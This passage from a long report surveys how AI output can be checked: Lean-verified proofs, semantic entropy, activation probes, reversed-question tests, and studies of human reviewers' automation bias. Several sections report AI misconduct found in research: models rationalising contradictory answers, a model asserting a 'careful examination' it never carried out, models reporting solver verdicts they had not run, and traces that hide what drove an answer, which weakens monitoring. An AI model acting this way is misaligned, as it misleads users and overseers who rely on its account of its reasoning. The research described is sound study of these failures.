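Those percentages differ by only about three errors, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The researchers also kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which probably made the test easier than real refereeing. Before looking for errors, both methods compared the theorem being proved with the assigned problem, which helps catch solutions that prove a different theorem without saying so.

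Even after eight runs, the method using GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors in the 100 research papers. Larger models from the same family did better on a subset of the papers, but a pass from this method is still much weaker evidence than a pass from Lean.

### The local smoothing proof

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply at some moment, but according to the conjecture they cannot stay that way for long, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension.

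The models produced the final proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). OpenAI has published both. Translating a proof into Lean can take experts months or years, but this one took a day, even though the result is at the frontier of the field.

The method is at its strongest here. Lean has checked the long, unfamiliar argument, so a mathematician doesn't have to decide whether it is convincing. They only have to compare the formal statement with Sogge's conjecture, checking that it covers every dimension and measures focusing in the standard way, over the full range of cases. Specialists have worked with this conjecture for 35 years and know exactly how it should be stated. The formal statements of the obscure problems in OpenAI's release of 372 results are harder to check, because fewer people would notice a slight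 error.

A certificate also doesn't explain the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. A model solved a quantum computing problem that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He calls OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

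### Why law and empirical science have no equivalent

Lean works for mathematics because mathematicians broadly agree on the axioms and can define their terms exactly. Later discoveries cannot overturn a theorem that has been proved from those axioms.

Legal rules have exceptions, and a new fact can overturn a conclusion. In the earlier question about the deadline for appealing against the Department of Veterans Affairs, a model might translate Rule 4(a)(1)(A) as "every civil appeal is due within 30 days". From that rule and the premise "this is a civil appeal", a solver will confirm the wrong deadline. Adding the 60-day rule for federal agencies as another premise doesn't remove this conclusion, because in standard logic a conclusion still follows when premises are added. The translator has to write the exception into the first rule, and so must already know about it.

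Once a lawyer has chosen the rule, software can verify the remaining steps, such as the calculation that 60 days from May 1 is June 30. Programming languages for law, such as Catala, can give strong guarantees about carefully encoded rules. But most legal disputes are about which rule applies, what a word like "reasonable" covers, or what happened, and there is no agreed list of axioms for any of these questions.

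Empirical science poses a different problem because its conclusions go beyond its evidence. Suppose a drug lowered blood pressure in all 200 patients in a trial. It could still fail in the next patient, so a solver will return "neutral" on the claim that it works in general. The solver will do the same for every generalisation from a sample, good or bad. Adding the premise "future patients will respond like these 200" makes the argument valid but moves all the uncertainty into that premise. Judging the premise requires knowing how the researchers recruited the patients and what else could have lowered their blood pressure.

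It is unclear whether the models' own skill in mathematics carries over to other fields. Marcus (2026) argues in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the new system could be a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean that doesn't generalise at all, and that OpenAI has disclosed too little to tell which. Even if the skill does carry over, a legal memo or clinical paper won't come with a Lean certificate.

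## Comparing repeated answers and reading internal signals

A checker who has no source to consult or formal proof to run can still ask the model the same question again and see whether the answer changes. A checker with access to the model's internals can also read the numbers the model computes as it writes. Either way, the checker is looking for signs that the answer is a guess, not examining the argument.

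### Semantic entropy

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so asking a question twice can produce two different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe asking a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The researchers call an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary a confabulation.

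Their method measures how much the meaning of the answer varies:

1. Ask the model the question several times. They used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

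Suppose six of ten samples name G12C, three name G12D and one names something else. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten different answers would give ln 10, about 2.30. Ten that agree give 0, because ln 1 = 0.

Ten samples that all name G12D also score 0. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so a mistake the model repeats every time gets the same score as a fact it reliably gets right. Gemini's three matching wrong answers to Martin Hairer's question would also score 0.

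Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, from trivia to school mathematics. The usual score for such tests is the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for plain entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer.

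The grouping step can cause false alarms. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts are harder to compare because two good biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the claim. This method did better than asking the model whether the claim was true, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

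### When the model repeats its mistake

Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't help with consistent errors, so its value depends on how common those are. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats in every sample and found that they persist or even become more frequent as models get larger. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that study's AUROC for semantic entropy as 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that did not. An AUROC below 0.5 is unsurprising here because a fully repeated error has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can have a lower entropy.

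Popular misconceptions produce many such errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers varied more than right ones, but not enough to tell them apart.

On hard questions, agreement among a model's repeated answers can be nearly useless as a sign that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the items. Its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those items and 52% of all items, so trusting only the high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by four percentage points.

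GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step. Its majority answer was wrong on 42% of all items but only 28% of those with high agreement. Agreement can therefore be informative for one model and almost useless for another from the same family.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. According to Althoubi's summary, shuffling them cut majority accuracy from 50% to 29%. Anyone who uses repeated sampling on multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options between samples.

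The course participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which model versions they used, so the exact figures are uncertain. Ding reran part of the comparison with fixed model versions and again found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer more often than the smaller model when asked repeatedly, but was no more accurate. A small exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 suggested the same pattern.

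Long answers add another problem because one false claim leads to more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied small open models and found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run. The later fabrications were almost four times as common. If an answer contains an invented court case, for example, the invented holding may vary little from sample to sample. A checker who finds one fabricated claim should therefore check the claims that build on it, even if they look consistent across samples.

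### Samples from reasoning models

Writing a reasoning trace before the answer changes how a model's errors are distributed. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, with everything else unchanged, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives five wrong answers and four are identical, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, a rate of 60%.

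In all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning than without. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Asking the same question again is therefore less likely to expose an error when the model uses reasoning.

But reasoning models are also wrong less often. With reasoning on, the models got fewer than half of their samples right on about 14% of problems, compared with 37% with it off. Althoubi found that these two effects roughly cancelled out for majority voting. The answers are better overall, but the remaining errors are harder for a checker to find.

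Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by a model's confidence in its own tokens. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, none reliably beat a plain majority vote. With reasoning off, the smaller Qwen3 model's answers were more likely to be correct when it assigned them a higher probability, but with reasoning on, they were more likely to be wrong.

Comparing reasoning traces as well as answers can help detect faulty reasoning. In an example from Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, a model was asked for the headquarters city of a multinational founded by Robert Smith. Three of four samples gave New York. One reached it through Smith Barney, another through Ogilvy, and a third considered Procter & Gamble before settling on "Smith & Nance". The answers agreed, but the traces showed that the model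 had no stable idea which company the question meant.

Their method, RACE, first uses a small model to cut each trace down to the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds up four scores:

- how much the steps of the main trace contradict the other traces
- how much the answers vary
- how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers
- how many of the names in the original trace are missing from the shortened one, as a sign of speculation

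On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, RACE had an AUROC of 0.78–0.81 for six reasoning models. The original semantic entropy method scored 0.52–0.56, little better than chance. SINdex, a newer method that also compares only the answers, scored 0.74–0.78. Most of the improvement thus came from comparing answers better, and also reading the reasoning traces added three or four points. Comparing the full traces without shortening them first did much worse than SINdex.

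RACE took about 49% longer than producing a single answer when the extra samples ran in parallel. That is a modest delay, but the test counted only whether the final answer was wrong, so it doesn't show whether RACE can find a faulty step behind a correct answer.

*InfoDensity* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty about its next token within a single trace. Across five models and four mathematics datasets, this uncertainty ended lower, on average, in correct traces than in incorrect ones. These averages don't show how reliably the measure would tell an individual correct trace from an incorrect one, and a user needs the token probabilities to compute it.

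### Probes

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that developers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the text is false. The simplest kind computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here, h is the list of activations for a token, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b to fit labelled examples.

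In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They prompted models for long, detailed answers, and some of the prompts were about court cases or asked for references. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not, and the probes learned from those labels.

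For Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The probe adds almost no computing time, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to generate many extra answers.

When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A probe trained on such labels may learn some of the procedure's mistakes.

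Probes can catch some of the repeated errors that sampling misses. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 on the TruthfulQA misconceptions, while *The Confidence Manifold* reports 0.77–0.92 for probes. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that all four detection methods it tested had clear limitations on repeated errors, but that probing a second model's activations improved the results.

### Probes on unfamiliar material

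A probe learns whatever separates the good examples from the bad ones in its training data, which may have nothing to do with truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in RAGTruth, a popular dataset with three tasks, where the task itself helps separate the two. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when the task was to write text from structured data, compared with about half of its other answers.

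A detector can therefore score well by recognising the task. Dubanowska and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.71 with the crude rule of flagging every answer to the structured-data task. The leading detector, which uses the model's internals, scored 0.73–0.75. They also found that scores for detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth fell to 0.44–0.56 on another dataset.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar case. A probe distinguished deductive from other reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the entire result.

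Other studies found better transfer. In *HACK* (2025), probes lost less than 5% when the prompt style changed but the trivia dataset stayed the same. Obeso and colleagues trained probes only to spot invented entities in long answers, but found that the probes also worked on short answers, text from other models, and wrong answers to mathematics problems.

The difference is probably in the training. Obeso and colleagues used varied prompts and a narrow target, while the detectors that failed were trained on a narrow set of tasks to detect hallucination in general. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets, such as whether the model has information about a particular person or place. They also recommend testing a detector on a dataset it has never seen and comparing it with a crude rule like theirs. A buyer should ask for both results, because an AUROC measured on the training dataset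 is a poor guide to how the probe will perform on a legal memo.

The other obstacle is that only the provider can read the activations of a model like ChatGPT or Claude, so customers cannot run this kind of probe. They can instead feed the finished text to an open model and probe that model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.763 for this approach on its own. A detector that did not use a probe scored higher, at 0.792.

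The probe's score also fell to about 0.40 on text from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. This lower score is more relevant to many users because newer models make fewer errors, though adjusting the alarm threshold might improve it.

### Asking the question differently

Changing the question requires no special access, and the simplest change is to reword it. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reworded questions before sampling the answers. This, combined with a better way of grouping the answers, improved detection on two standard datasets.

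Rewording a question exposes only errors that depend on the wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong in every version from those it gets right in at least one. It calls the stable errors "confabulations", a term Farquhar and colleagues use for unstable ones.

Reversing the question is a stricter test because the correct answer must change. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues in the RACE paper, asked models pairs of questions such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and "Does Buffalo, New York have larger area than Lota, Chile?" The two areas differ, so answering yes to both, or no to both, is a contradiction.

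They used 4,834 such pairs about places, people, books and films, and asked each question 20 times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much more accurate on one question than on the other, and if the difference matched its general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. These conditions are meant to exclude random errors.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
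| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |

Each trace looked coherent on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually denied that Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, is south of the Ajay River in India. When asked the reverse, it almost always denied that the river is south of the salt flat. Models often used one fact or date for the first question and a different one for the second. In other pairs of questions, they kept the same facts but changed the argument.

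Two patterns suggest rationalisation rather than just poor memory. A model that barely remembers a date could produce a different one each time, but that wouldn't explain why the errors lean in one direction. Nor would it explain the pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which made up a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs among the models with enough cases to analyse. As further evidence, a probe could predict about two-thirds of the variation in how often Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to different types of question, using the model's activations on the question before it had written any reasoning.

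A manual check suggested that about 2% of the question pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguity could account for some of the contradictions in the models with the lowest rates.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table has no rates for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The stronger models and those with extended reasoning contradicted themselves least, so contradictions on such simple comparisons are probably rare now. Other kinds of unfaithfulness have lasted longer. In the contract experiment described earlier, models from 2025 and 2026 reported verdicts as if they came from a solver, though the models had not run one.

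Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave models questions from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and looked for correct answers that rested on plainly illogical steps. One question asked for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single case for n = 2, which failed, and then stated that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, though its trace contained no such examination. For all three developers tested, models with extended reasoning took these shortcuts less often than their counterparts without it.

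Anyone can use the reversal test to check an important argument. For example, a lawyer could ask a model in one conversation whether a notice was valid and in a new one whether it was invalid. The wording should be neutral to avoid inviting sycophancy. If the answers conflict, at least one argument has a false premise or an invalid step. Even if the answers agree, both may be wrong.

### What an unfaithful trace means for a checker

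Researchers can also test a trace by stopping it after each sentence and asking the model for its answer at that point, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model probably wrote the second half to fit a conclusion it had already reached. The experiment with planted slips supports this interpretation, since DeepSeek-R1 models often gave the right final answer even though the arithmetic written above it was wrong.

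An unfaithful trace can still contain a sound argument, as when a model remembers the answer 1/4 and writes out a division by 16 to justify it. Someone who needs only a proof, or a legal argument whose authorities they have read, can check the premises and steps without knowing whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer.

The premises need particular care, because a model that tends to answer yes can pick a date that supports a yes and then reason validly from that date.

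But the trace is not a reliable record of why the model answered as it did. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and its trace cites a lack of experience. Even if the applicant does lack experience, that may not be why the model rejected them. The employer would learn more by changing only the applicant's name or age and asking again.

Safety researchers face the same problem when they monitor models. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls traces a boon for this work because they can reveal undesirable behaviour, such as deception, that the final output leaves out. A plan to deceive in the trace is good reason to investigate, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, because the trace may omit whatever drove the answer.

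## What human reviewers catch and miss

Most of the checks described so far end with a person, who clears the false alarms, reads the cited page or decides whether to accept a premise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. But people can fail to catch errors, as the lawyers who filed invented cases did.

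Researchers can measure a human reviewer like any other verifier, often with planted errors.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

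Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below the no-advice baseline.

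Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

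Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained an error or a harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65–75%) failed to deal with each error properly. Physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

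Results from ordinary practice are less alarming. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes from cases with and without the chatbot, so the physicians were probably not copying its assessments. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

### Long explanations and short traces

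*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well lay readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to trivia and exam questions, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

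When participants read the models' usual explanations, their estimates of whether the answers were correct had an AUC of 0.59–0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75–0.78 on the same answers, so it contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64–115 words) than in those with short ones (24–34 words), but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a negligible difference.

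Those readers mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. People do much better when the text contains everything they need. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in traces from GPT-5, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the problem. The traces averaged under four steps, and the 50 participants knew they were looking for errors. With plain step-by-step traces, they identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct traces.

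Participants were worse at checking traces with more elaborate layouts. When the trace set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time, and their false alarm rate was 19.2%. Yet this was the most popular of the six formats, chosen as favourite by 26% of participants, so asking users which layout they like is a poor way for a buyer to choose one. Each participant judged each format only once, and not every format had planted errors in the factual questions, so the exact differences between formats are uncertain.

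### Sources, contradictions and stated uncertainty

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes people accept an answer. Each of the 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model that was wrong on half of them. The table shows how often participants' answers matched Theta's.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
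|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the reduction for wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.

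Theta's error rate makes explanations look worse than they would with a better model. If a model were right 90% of the time and people agreed with it at the rates in the table, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 63% to 72%, because most of the extra agreement would be with correct answers. But people would still accept more of the wrong answers, which reviewers are there to catch.

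Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, which could explain the difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which readers can't assume of a model's citations.

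Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. A model that stops contradicting itself but still makes mistakes would give readers fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

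A model's stated uncertainty can help reviewers if it matches the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses in which "I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" corresponded to the model's internal confidence. Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw these responses. But their own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. Reviewers therefore also need a way to refer doubtful answers for further checking.

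General warnings seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". It also describes 77 people who worked with a model that gave them planted misinformation. Those who relied least on the model had read the task carefully, while those who relied most on it often skipped that step and copied whole paragraphs.

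### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who works out an answer before seeing the model's has something to compare it with. Requiring reviewers to do this is an example of what researchers call cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 can reduce overreliance on AI.

People who commit to an answer before seeing advice can also ignore good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice in courts, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, which is a poor result if the algorithm is usually right.

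Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports on a randomised study in which about 100 law students wrote a legal analysis without AI, then used AI to revise it. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this could be chance, since a memo that gets an unusually high mark tends to get a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. The result is still a good reason to keep the first draft and justify each change.

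Students who had used AI to synthesise the legal materials also wrote better analyses when they later worked without it. So seeing a model's work first can help someone still learning the material. The case for forming a judgment before seeing the model's work is stronger when the person's job is to catch the model's mistakes.

### When the pair does worse than one of them

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

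When participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues overruled the model on exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right on 39% of those questions. This suggests that reviewers who can't tell when the model is wrong will often overrule it when it is right.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

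Human review adds most when the reviewer has information the system lacks. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Those judges seemed better at using information outside the algorithm, such as aggravating circumstances.

Beating the better of the two is also a harsh standard. A court can't let a model decide cases alone, so it needs to know whether reviewers do better with the model than without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 law students, who checked whether debt collectors had met the legal requirements to win a case that the debtor had not contested. Some worked alone, and others had AI recommendations with the supporting quotes and tables highlighted in the case files.

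With the tool, students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The biggest gains were on requirements that involved a lot of searching. The task suits AI assistance because the requirements are fixed and the evidence is in the file. A tool can't highlight an unstated premise in a new legal argument in the same way, because no passage contains it.

### Rare errors and little time

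Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

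This pattern suggests that when people expect few faults, they demand stronger evidence before calling something a fault. That is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, but in a legal or medical document a miss is usually far more harmful.

Taking a majority vote among several reviewers doesn't help here. If three independent reviewers each miss 51.1% of faults, a majority vote misses about 52%. Acting on a flag from any one of them would cut the miss rate to about 13% (0.511³), but would also cause more false alarms. Real reviewers tend to miss the same items, so the gain would be smaller.

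People may also check longer work less carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python oversee a coding agent. Some of the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not detect, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

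Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. Those who felt they had checked more thoroughly than usual were somewhat more likely to have caught it, so asking reviewers what they checked may be more informative than asking whether they are sure.

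A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often, which fits the idea that visible failures make people more alert.

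Time pressure limits how carefully reviewers can check. Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend four minutes on each default judgment, checking more than a dozen requirements in about 55 pages, or about four seconds a page. Trained research assistants needed 14.1 minutes. The study's audit of 188 judgments that the court had granted found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, and 32% had errors that should have been corrected before judgment was granted. The audit doesn't prove that haste caused these misses.

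### A review procedure

These results suggest the following procedure. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but not the whole.

1. **Decide first.** Before opening the model's answer, the reviewer writes a provisional answer or a list of what a correct one must establish. Cognitive forcing has support from other tasks, but these experiments did not test it on finding faulty steps in long arguments.
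2. **Show plain steps and quoted evidence.** Lim and colleagues tested plain steps on short problems, and Worledge and colleagues tested highlighted quotations on court files.
3. **Record each check.** For every consequential claim, the reviewer opens the source and marks the claim as supported, unsupported or unchecked. Kim and colleagues found better answers among people who opened sources, but did not test making it compulsory.
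4. **Set a realistic workload.** A timed trial on similar documents shows how long a proper check takes. The evidence that more time improves detection is only a correlation.
5. **Plant known errors and give feedback.** Epping and colleagues tested a version of this on medical images.
6. **Act on any single flag.** A second reviewer works independently, and a flag from either one sends the item to an expert. This rests on the arithmetic above.

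The evidence for the fifth step comes from a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, in which 290 people labelled blood cells online. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The researchers mixed in other images with known answers and told people immediately whether they were right. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. It is unknown whether this works for legal or scientific text.

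Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many errors a reviewer has missed. Suppose a coordinator plants ten errors in a batch of memos, and the reviewer finds six of them plus three real ones. The reviewer caught 60% of the planted errors, so the batch probably had about 3/0.6 = 5 real errors, of which two remain. This estimate is rough because, with only ten planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 85%. If the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, the estimate of missed errors will also be too low.

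A running record of reviewers' results on planted errors is also useful for accountability. The EU's AI Act addresses reviewers' awareness of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a psychological bias usually takes multiple data points, which the record would supply. The coordinator must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the documents go out.

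## Testing a verification tool before deployment

An office can use planted errors to test a verification tool, just as it can to test a human reviewer. It usually has to run the test itself, because a tool's error rates depend on the documents, the kinds of fault in them and the model that wrote them. A test that a tool must pass before anyone relies on it is called an acceptance test.

### The acceptance test

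Suppose a journal wants to screen the references in submitted papers. Its test could go like this:

1. Define the faults and the harm of each. An invented paper is clearly a fault, but the journal has to decide whether a real paper with the wrong conference attached is one too. A miss puts a false source into print, while a false alarm can lead to an accusation against an honest author.
2. Collect real cases from the intended use, including text from the models that the journal's authors use.
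3. Plant known errors in further cases, since real faults may be too rare to measure recall.
4. Have at least two experts label every item without seeing the tool's verdicts, and report how often they agreed before settling their differences.
5. Fix the model version, prompt, threshold and pass mark in advance, using cases kept apart from the test.
6. Run the test once and report misses and false alarms for each type of fault, with confidence intervals.

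*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on 2,526 references, and its results show what can go wrong when a test leaves out a step. The top-ranked tool changed when real works cited with wrong details no longer counted as faults. Rewording the prompt changed the same model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. After an audit, the researchers also had to relabel 27 references in the main set as real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them, and without the audit those false alarms would have counted as correct detections.

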